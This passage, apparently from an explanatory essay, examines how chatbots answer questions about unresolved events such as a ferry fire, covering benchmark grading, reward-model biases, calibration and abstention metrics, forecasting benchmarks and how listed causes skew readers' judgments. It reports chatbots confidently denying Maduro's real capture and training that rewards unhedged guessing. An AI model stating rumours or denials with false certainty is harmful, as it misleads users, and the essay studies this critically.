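The choice of score can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and its gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, according to the company's *Why language models hallucinate*. By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better. But it was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini −51 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

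The same problem can make a useful fix look like a failure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, reports a test in which four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for every model, but it also removed some correct answers. Accuracy therefore fell, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the change.

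News researchers sometimes grade this way too. In the April test without answer options, Suzgun and colleagues marked replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect. That was reasonable because the answers had been published, but a company that trained a chatbot to do well on such a test would be teaching it to guess when a search fails.

It is less clear how much this explains answers about unresolved events. The arithmetic shows that the usual grading gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under different grading rules to see how much its behaviour changed. Benchmarks also need an answer key, so they rarely include questions that nobody can answer yet. If benchmarks are why chatbots guess about the ferry, the guessing must carry over from questions that have answers. That seems plausible, and another remedy would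 be to include unresolved events in benchmarks and give a full point for the answer "investigators have not named a cause".

Some testers have started to change the instructions they give models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. But it tests them without web search, so it can't show how they handle rumours they find online.

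Instructions like these may not be enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models under scoring rules like those in the *Nature* paper. Moon added a line instructing the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With the threshold at 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But when Moon kept the line and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen. Offering the models a phrase for abstaining affected their answers far more than the penalty for being wrong did.

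A chatbot could therefore learn to say "I don't know" very often without getting better at choosing when to say it. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon notes that the four leading models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, they would still have scored higher by never answering.

### What raters and reward models prefer

Many developers use people's preferences to improve a model after pretraining. Human raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Traits that raters favor or the reward model scores highly for the wrong reasons can become more common in the chatbot's answers.

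Confident wording is one such feature, at least when it takes the form of a plain statement. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with statements that included hedges or words expressing certainty. A reward model gave the plain statements an average score of 4.03 and those with words of certainty 0.82. Human raters didn't favour words of certainty either, but they tended to reject answers that contained hedges. The first of the three ferry answers, "A battery on board overheated and started the fire", is a plain statement of the kind that scored best, and it sounds final without a word like "definitely".

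More recent reward models have the same problem. A good one should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. Their accuracy in recognising correct answers also fell by an average of 22.6% when those answers contained a hedge. Training a chatbot against such a reward model would teach it to leave out "I am not sure" even when its answer is wrong.

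Moon found a related effect in open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence was about nine percentage points higher in the versions that had gone through preference training than in the versions from the stage before. The developers may have changed other things between the stages, so preference training might not account for the whole difference.

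Reward models also like lists. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took answers to ordinary questions and had an AI model rewrite them to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. When the feature was list formatting, preference models chose the list 89.5% of the time. (Preference models include reward models and general chatbots that developers use as judges.)

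Human raters contributed to the reward models' bias toward lists. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several of these models, raters chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it. New raters in the experiment mostly favored lists too. So a company whose reward model matched human taste perfectly would probably still get a chatbot that writes a lot of lists.

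People and reward models disagreed more about vague answers, which make many general claims instead of a few specific ones. The reward models went against the majority of human raters on these answers more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may have penalised vague statements less in the original data because such statements are harder to prove false. The second ferry answer, a list of general statements about ferry fires, is both vague and hard to prove false. However, the tests of vagueness used questions about language technology, so they don't show how a reward model would score an answer about a fire.

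Grading with checklists could add to the problem. Some developers score answers against a list of criteria instead of asking which answer people prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer. A checklist for the ferry question might include a point for mentioning arson and another for mentioning batteries. It would be less likely to include a point for leaving out a cause that nobody has evidence for.

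Researchers have reduced some of these biases, at least in reward models. The method in *One Bias After Another* made every model tested more willing to accept hedges. The models also became more selective, preferring direct wording when they could identify the correct answer and hedged wording when they couldn't, which is close to what an unresolved event requires. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which the exaggerated answer was worse. Disagreement with human raters fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, although the average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated answers fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10 percentage points.

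Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that when developers penalise a single feature, such as length, the model may learn to exploit a different one. Penalising length can also remove useful information, such as the time and the state of the investigation in the third ferry answer.

Companies don't publish the reward models behind ChatGPT or Gemini, so outsiders can't check whether they have applied fixes like these. In OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on almost none. A company can therefore change how often its models guess, though the figures don't show which part of the training caused the difference.

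### Denying an event that has happened

A chatbot can also answer too confidently that something did *not* happen. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on the day of Maduro's capture, the magazine WIRED asked the free versions of several chatbots about it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen" and then "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured." ChatGPT suggested that the user had mixed this up with real events that people describe misleadingly online.

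Perplexity also denied the capture and said that sensational claims about it probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. WIRED's executive editor asked the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for an explanation. Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google had not made the same mistake.

The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so it contained nothing about January 2026. WIRED therefore described the errors as expected behaviour. But data that stops in 2024 can't show that something did not happen in 2026. Without a search, ChatGPT could accurately have written only that its information was too old to confirm or rule out the event.

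CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) also rejected WIRED's explanation. When CJR asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web this time and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. CJR concluded that the main fault lay in the decision whether to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so software decides which questions need it, and companies don't disclose how. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it.

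The comparison rests on a few replies, and far more coverage was available by 5 January. But Trump had already announced the capture on the morning of WIRED's test, and other chatbots got it right, so a lack of news reports can't explain ChatGPT's denial.

This kind of error makes false premises harder to deal with, because a model whose information stops in 2024 cannot distinguish a question about Maduro's capture from one with an invented detail. Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support "the premise of your question". If developers train a chatbot to reject doubtful premises more often but don't make it search first, it may correct more false rumours and also deny more real events.

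A search doesn't always solve the problem, because a model can still rely on older information instead of what it finds. In the BBC test, 8.2% of errors occurred when a chatbot found relevant evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or older information. This accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors.

Companies can also address outdated information in the *system prompt*, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question. Suzgun and colleagues compared the two system prompts that companies had published, Claude's and Grok's. Claude's includes the date its knowledge ends and an instruction to let the user know that it "often can't know either way" about later events. Grok's describes its knowledge as "continuously updated" with "no strict knowledge cutoff". Claude's instruction is better for a chatbot that has not searched. With search on, though, Grok scored higher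 than Claude on the BBC questions, and the researchers caution that the two products differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to the prompts.

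## Whether a chatbot's hedges match the evidence

Suppose a chatbot answers the ferry question with "It was probably a battery." The word "probably" could reflect the model's own confidence, how often its answers of this kind are right, or how much the public evidence shows about this fire. Researchers have often compared hedges with the first two but rarely with the public evidence, which matters most on the first morning.

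### Three things a hedge can track

A model's *internal confidence* in an answer is how likely it is to give that answer. Researchers can estimate this by asking the model the same question many times. If 19 out of 20 replies name a battery as the cause, its internal confidence in that cause is about 95%. *Accuracy* is the share of its answers that turn out to be right. The *public evidence* is whatever anyone could check at the time, and it can leave a question open even when a model always gives the same answer.

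Suppose a search returns fifteen posts that all copy one claim that a battery was to blame. Open models tend to favour a claim that several sources repeat, so nearly every reply might blame the battery. If 40% of early claims like this prove right, "It was almost certainly a battery" would match the model's internal confidence but not its accuracy. It would also hide that investigators have found nothing yet. A year later, investigators may have published the cause, but a model without search could still give a different answer each time. "I'm not sure" would then describe the model's confidence correctly, even though the question is settled.

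In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers should make a model's hedges match its internal confidence, a goal they call *faithful uncertainty*. A model should be able to detect that it would answer differently if asked again, even though it may be unable to tell which of its answers are false. They accept that a faithful model would still make "honest mistakes" when it is confident and wrong, and that only more knowledge can remove those. In the ferry case nobody has that knowledge yet, so a perfectly faithful chatbot could be confident in the battery rumour and state it without a hedge.

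A model's internal confidence is also a poor guide to whether a question has an answer at all. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this in five small open models, measuring confidence by the probability that each model assigned to its own words. The score, AUROC, is here the chance that a random answerable question gets higher confidence than a random unanswerable one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. Confidence scored only 0.54 to 0.67, though it scored 0.64 to 0.84 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

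Wagner also used real questions from Reddit, half of which contained false premises. On these questions, confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, so the models answered the faulty questions about as fluently as the sound ones. Signals inside the models scored higher, at 0.69 to 0.73, which means the models held some information about the premises that their confidence didn't reflect. Telling a model to check premises first helped little, because it then challenged sound premises too.

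### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It gives another 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

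A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still give uninformative hedges. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that says it is "60% sure" of every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its readers can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that got a quarter of its answers wrong and whose confidence separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value in published tests. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The researchers therefore prefer that models give uncertain answers with a hedge instead of withholding them.

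### Scoring a forecast of the ferry fire

The *Brier score* takes both calibration and informativeness into account. A forecaster gives each possible outcome a probability *p*. Once the outcome is known, *o* is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest:

Brier score = Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is 2. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) notes that in this version, a forecast that gives *K* outcomes equal probability always scores 1 − 1/*K*, or 0.75 for four causes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) divides the sum by the number of outcomes, so readers should check the formula before comparing scores from different benchmarks.

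A confident forecast for the ferry gives battery 90%, fuel leak 4%, arson 2% and something else 4%. A spread forecast, based on the invented record of ten past fires, gives the same causes 20%, 30%, 10% and 40%. If investigators find a fuel leak, the spread forecast scores 0.2² + (0.3 − 1)² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.70.

| Investigators find | Confident forecast | Spread forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.01 | 0.90 |
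| Fuel leak | 1.73 | 0.70 |
| Arson | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Something else | 1.73 | 0.50 |

Nobody can calculate either forecast's score on the first morning, because the formula includes the inquiry's finding. If the inquiry takes a year, the company may have replaced the chatbot by then. Some inquiries never settle the cause, and a tester would have to leave those events out, which could bias the test towards events with simple explanations.

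We also can't tell from a single finding which forecaster was better. If a battery did cause the fire, the confident forecast scores almost perfectly, even though it was premature. Over many fires with the same mix of causes as those on record, the confident forecast would average 1.39 and the spread one 0.70. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities they believe, so it doesn't reward guessing the way right-or-wrong grading does.

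A good Brier score can still hide overconfidence, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns. For yes-or-no questions, this score is usually the average squared error in the "yes" probability, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to events that happen 85% of the time, and 5% to an equal number of events that happen 15% of the time. This forecaster would score about 0.14. Someone who always said 50% would be perfectly calibrated on these events but would score 0.25, which is worse. A reader deciding whether to avoid ferries with batteries needs the probability to be right, so testers should report calibration as well.

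Most chatbot answers contain no percentages to score. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's confidence ratings for many hedging expressions and built a tool that turns a hedge into a number. A tester could use such a tool to give "probably a battery" a Brier score, but the score would depend on the number the tool assigns to "probably".

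### Whether hedging words track internal confidence

A chatbot might use "probably" differently from most people and still use it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), Liu and Cohan looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedge per sentence. They then sampled extra answers to the same question and had another model check which ones contradicted each sentence:

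internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ extra answers)

If 5 out of 20 extra answers contradicted "It was probably a battery", the internal confidence in that sentence would be 75%. The model's internal confidence for the word "probably" is the average over every sentence containing it.

Within one set of questions, these averages predicted GPT-5's internal confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 11 percentage points. When the averages came from a different set of questions, the error rose to 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all corresponded to similar levels of confidence. Someone who has learned what a chatbot's "probably" means in answers about history can't assume that it means the same in answers about a fire.

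Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of that agreement came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. It did not fall for a smaller Qwen model. So for most of these models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

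Other researchers compare a model's internal confidence with how certain its wording sounds to people. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a score that is 1 when the two match perfectly, 0.5 when they are unrelated and 0 when they are reversed. It then trains models on answers whose hedges match the models' internal confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models are far from this goal and usually sound confident even when they would give conflicting answers to the same question. They also explain that training on fixed examples can teach a model false uncertainty, because an example may teach it to answer "I don't know" about a fact it has learned since the example was written.

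Asking a chatbot to give its confidence as a number instead of a word may not help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, regardless of how good the explanations were.

### Whether hedged answers are wrong more often

Hedges can be a useful warning even if they poorly reflect a model's internal confidence. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped answers from two open models by the wording each model used to describe its own knowledge, then checked how many answers in each group were right.

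| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: correct | Llama: answers | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Both models were right less often when they sounded less sure, so their hedges are worth taking seriously. But Qwen's "likely" answers were wrong more often than right. It also stated 67% of its answers plainly, with no signal of how sure it was, and about four in ten of those were wrong.

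This test used questions with known answers, and low accuracy can have causes other than weak evidence. To connect confidence to evidence more directly, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models on the same problems with different amounts and kinds of evidence in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. Before answering, each model estimated how likely it was to answer correctly from the evidence it had. The method cut the Brier score by up to 60% across medical diagnosis and questions that require combining several facts, and the models' confidence changed with which evidence was present as well as how much.

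In the ferry case, a model trained this way should be much less confident after three anonymous posts than after an investigators' report. However, Li and colleagues could train their model only because every medical case had a known diagnosis to check against. To do the same for unresolved events, a developer would need a large collection of old events that includes both the early evidence, rumours included, and the eventual findings.

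### Measuring abstention

When nobody knows the answer, a model may do better to abstain than to hedge a guess. Testers usually measure this with two numbers:

precision = justified abstentions ÷ all abstentions

recall = justified abstentions ÷ all questions that called for abstention

Suppose 40 out of 100 questions concern facts that nobody has established. A chatbot abstains on 30 questions, including 24 of those 40. Its precision is 24/30, or 80%, and its recall is 24/40, or 60%. A chatbot that always abstained would have 100% recall but only 40% precision, so a tester needs both numbers. Many papers combine them in an *F1 score*, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 69% in this example.

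The result also depends on what counts as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes answers that express uncertainty or give caveats, so both a bare "I don't know" and the third ferry answer, which reports that investigators have not named a cause, would count. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) also includes partial information that doesn't commit to an answer, so the second ferry answer, which lists known causes of ferry fires, might count too.

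### Tests with questions that nobody can answer

*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the larger collections of questions without a definite answer. The researchers paid people to write 3,437 of these questions and matched them with a similar number of answerable ones. The unanswerable set includes 659 questions about the future, such as which stock will perform best in ten years, and 437 about unsolved problems, such as whether one physical theory can explain everything. The rest are ambiguous, hypothetical, a matter of opinion or based on a false assumption. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reached an F1 score of 76% at telling the two sets apart.

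AbstentionBench draws on these questions and 19 other datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The models did best on questions with unknown answers, and recall was close to perfect on one small set. They did worse on questions with missing context or false premises. Across all the datasets, recall averaged 71% for the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, and 69% for GPT-4o. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so the models rarely abstained without good reason.

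Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Qwen2.5 32B abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, but a version trained to reason did so on only 43%. For a similar pair of Llama models, the figures were 66% and 46%. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped, though they doubted that it would fix the underlying problem.

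The good results on unknown answers may not carry over to questions about the ferry. The wording of a question about the best stock in ten years shows that it has no answer yet. "What caused the fire?" is worded like thousands of questions that do have answers, so a model can tell that it is open only by checking the state of the investigation. In another set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Wagner found that a simple program could separate the two kinds from their wording alone, with an AUROC of 0.87.

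AbstentionBench has a category for recent events, labeled "stale". For one of its datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions from October and December 2024 and marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed. The public knew the new answer, but the models' training data was too old to contain it. A model that can't search should abstain from such a question, but a chatbot with search should find the answer.

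### What search does to abstention

Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. For questions with unknown answers, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, the average abstention rate fell from 65.0% without search to 60.4% with it. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for the whole fall, so the result doesn't show that search generally makes models answer such questions too readily. Hermes3-3B's rate dropped from 80.5% to 35.6%, while the average for the other eight barely changed, from 63.1% to 63.5%. The effect was more widespread on questions with false premises, where seven of the nine models abstained less often with search.

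The main experiment searched a copy of Wikipedia, where a model is unlikely to find fifteen posts repeating a rumour. In further tests, noisier search results made the models search more than they needed to. The models abstained more often when the results contained negative evidence, which is material that counts against giving an answer. In the ferry case, the investigators' statement that they have no finding yet could make a model more likely to abstain, if the search returns it.

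*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models with questions based on pages published after the models' training data ended. Without search, 32.4% of replies denied the question's premise, as ChatGPT did when it denied Maduro's capture. The figure was 13.8% with one round of search and 17.5% with repeated rounds. A tester who counted every denial as a sensible refusal would credit models for false statements about real events.

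### Saying whose ignorance it is

When a chatbot declines to answer a question about an unresolved event, it should also make clear whether it found no report or investigators have no answer yet. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a similar distinction in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. Each model could answer a question, label the question itself as unanswerable, or say that the answer was beyond its own ability.

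On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered more questions correctly than any other model tested, but it scored only 29% (F1) at recognising the limits of its own knowledge, compared with 72% at recognising unanswerable questions. The much older GPT-4o scored 67% and 78%. Reasoning could also make models worse at recognising their limits. On mathematics problems, a large Qwen model scored 85% at recognising that a problem was beyond it, while its reasoning version scored zero, despite solving slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason may learn to treat every problem as solvable, and so attribute their failures to the question.

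The models couldn't search in this test, and "unanswerable" covered ambiguous questions as well as those nobody can answer. Still, a chatbot with Gemini's pattern of scores might tell readers that the cause of the fire is unknown when it had missed the report.

### Benchmarks with events that are still open

None of these abstention benchmarks is built around recent events whose facts nobody had yet established. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), for example, takes questions that scientific papers answer and removes the right answer from the options. For questions that are still open when a model receives them, one has to look at forecasting benchmarks.

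ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark made up entirely of questions with no known answer when they are asked. Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and regularly updated datasets. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Models give probabilities, and the benchmark calculates Brier scores once the answers are known. Until a prediction-market question resolves, the benchmark scores each forecast provisionally by its distance from the human crowd's latest forecast.

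AI models have become good at forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting site, beat the best AI systems in four successive quarters, but the last was in mid-2025. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, are too easy to work out from existing data. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection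 matters here because there is much less data on a one-off accident than on the weather.

These benchmarks show that AI systems can give sensible probabilities when someone tells them that a question is open and asks for a number. A person asking about the ferry does neither. In a forecasting test, the same model might give a 25% chance that a battery started the fire, yet tell that person that a battery did start it. ForecastBench wouldn't detect this because it collects probabilities and doesn't score the wording of an answer. It also gives no credit for abstaining, and fills in a missing forecast with 50% or the crowd's estimate.

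Most forecasting questions also concern future events, while the cause of the fire is already a fact, though nobody has established it. The closest match is a question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* about a country's economic output after the quarter has ended but before the official estimate is out. In that benchmark, the model is tested after the answer is known but sees only documents from before then. The same method could work for accidents. A tester could give a model with older training data everything published on the morning of a past ferry fire and ask what caused it, without waiting a year for the inquiry.

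Scoring answers against crowd forecasts in the meantime would be riskier for a fire than for an election. If the crowd had read the same battery rumour as the chatbot, repeating the rumour would earn the chatbot a good provisional score. But a tester can immediately check whether the answer correctly reports that investigators have not named a cause.

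## What a list of possible causes does to a reader's estimates

When a chatbot answers "What caused the fire?" by listing known causes of ferry fires, the list can change what a reader believes even if nothing in it is false, because people tend to give too little weight to explanations that aren't mentioned. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s with car faults, medical diagnoses and crime stories. Their experiments didn't use AI answers, so the findings apply to chatbots only if people treat a chatbot's list much as they treat a researcher's.

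### Why a car won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees* (published in 1978 and again as a book chapter in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven branches were a flat battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

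Another group of mechanics saw the tree without three of its branches. Cars still fail for the missing reasons, so this group should have counted all of those cases under "all other problems". But their estimate for that category rose by only about half as much as it should have.

Suppose, for example, that mechanics with the full tree put 40 cars in the three branches missing from the shorter tree and 10 in "all other problems". Mechanics with the shorter tree should then put 50 cars in "all other problems". If they move only half of the 40 there, they will put 30 in that category and the other 20 in the causes still on the list. Those causes will then seem more common without any new evidence.

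Non-mechanics made a much larger error. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate, though even they did not fully adjust for what was missing. Most people who ask a chatbot about a ferry fire know little about marine engines, so they probably resemble the non-mechanics.

Both groups of mechanics saw an "all other problems" branch. The second ferry answer lists batteries, fuel leaks and arson but has no such category, so its readers get even less of a reminder of other causes. The third answer ends with a note that the cause may be something else, which should help, but the mechanics' estimates suggest that readers will still give that possibility too little weight.

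Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three possible reasons for the error. The first is availability, because people may not think of the missing causes. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. For example, a mechanic might count a faulty starter cable as a battery problem when the "starting system" branch is removed. The third is credibility, because people may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

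A chatbot would need a different remedy for each of these explanations. If readers don't think of other causes, naming more of them should help. If readers assume that the chatbot has already listed everything important, telling them that the list is incomplete would be more useful.

### How support theory explains the error

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers the general explanation that people judge the probability of a *description* of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people rate "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" as a more likely cause of death than "homicide", although every homicide is one or the other.

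In the theory, each description has some *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here *s* stands for support. It depends partly on data and partly on impressions, such as how easily examples come to mind. The theory also assumes that *unpacking* a description, which means replacing it with its named parts, usually raises its support. If H consists of the parts H₁ and H₂, then:

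s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

People give the broad description H the least support when they judge it alone. Their support can rise if the description names both parts of H, and can rise further if they judge each part separately and the results are added. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) explain in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or draw their attention to ones they already knew.

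In the ferry case, suppose a reader gives a support of 3 to a battery, 2 to a fuel leak and 2 to "something else". The chatbot then replaces "something else" with an electrical fault, a galley fire and a dropped cigarette, and the reader gives each of these a support of 2.

| Cause | Support when packed | Estimate | Support when unpacked | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 3 | 43% | 3 | 27% |
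| Fuel leak | 2 | 29% | 2 | 18% |
| Something else | 2 | 29% | 6 | 55% |

The reader's estimate that the battery caused the fire falls from 43% to 27% without any new information about the fire. Before the other causes were named, the reader gave "something else" only a third of the total support they give those causes when considering each one.

Unpacking can also make a cause on the list seem more probable. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch of the fault tree more important when it appeared as two branches. Suppose the chatbot splits "battery" into "a charging fault" and "a damaged cell", each with a support of 2, and leaves "something else" packed. The battery explanations now have a total support of 4 out of 8, or 50%. If most of the posts a chatbot finds are about batteries, it could easily list several kinds of battery fault and give fuel a single entry.

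The wording of the question also affects the estimates. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of separate estimates exceeds 100% by more when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, such as how many fires out of 100 had a given cause. But asking about frequencies doesn't remove the problem, since the mechanics were estimating frequencies when they made their error.

### What doctors did with unnamed diagnoses

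Medical diagnosis resembles the ferry question in that a doctor has to weigh several possible causes with limited evidence. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition, so their estimates had to add up to 100%.

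| Diagnosis | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (by subtraction) | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

The doctors with the short list could have thought of appendicitis themselves, and "none of the above" included it. Yet the total probability they gave to diagnoses other than the first two was 19 percentage points lower than that given by doctors whose list named more of them. They also judged gastroenteritis about twice as likely as the doctors with the long list did.

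The theory's simple arithmetic doesn't fit these figures exactly. If the support for the two diagnoses had stayed the same, both estimates should have fallen by the same proportion, to about 19% for gastroenteritis and 12% for ectopic pregnancy. With about 30 doctors in each group, the mismatch could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show which estimates were more accurate, because the patient was fictional and had no confirmed diagnosis.

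The doctors with the short list gave the residual half of the total probability. The reminder in the third ferry answer might therefore help more than the mechanics would suggest, at least for readers who stop to assign probabilities.

In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes.

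| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dying in hospital | 14% |
| Leaving hospital but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living one to ten years | 55% |
| Living more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the averages add up to 164%. Each group overestimated the outcome it was asked about, relative to the frequencies in published research. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute this to attention. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because a physician asked whether a man will live one to ten years hardly needs a reminder that he could live longer. If attention is the cause, a reader who knows that galley fires happen could still neglect them while reading about batteries.

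To test whether people overestimate the chance of any outcome they are asked about, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so there was no excess here. The excess had appeared when the question named only one of several alternatives.

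In the experiments reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, however, such pairs of estimates sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, so Idson, Krantz and colleagues proposed an extension of support theory.

Even when a pair of estimates adds up to 100%, both can be wrong. Someone who gives the battery 60% and "not the battery" 40% may not have thought about fuel leaks, arson, galley fires or any of the other causes that "not the battery" includes, and may still feel that they have considered everything.

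### A vague list that changed a decision

In the experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues that most resembles a chatbot's answer, 148 medical students made a decision instead of estimating a probability. They read about a 43-year-old journalist with lupus, a fever and a headache, then decided whether to recommend a head scan. For half of the students, the description ended with "Obviously, many diagnoses are possible given this limited information, including sinusitis." For the other half, the same sentence listed sinusitis and four other conditions, including bleeding around the brain and an infection inside the skull.

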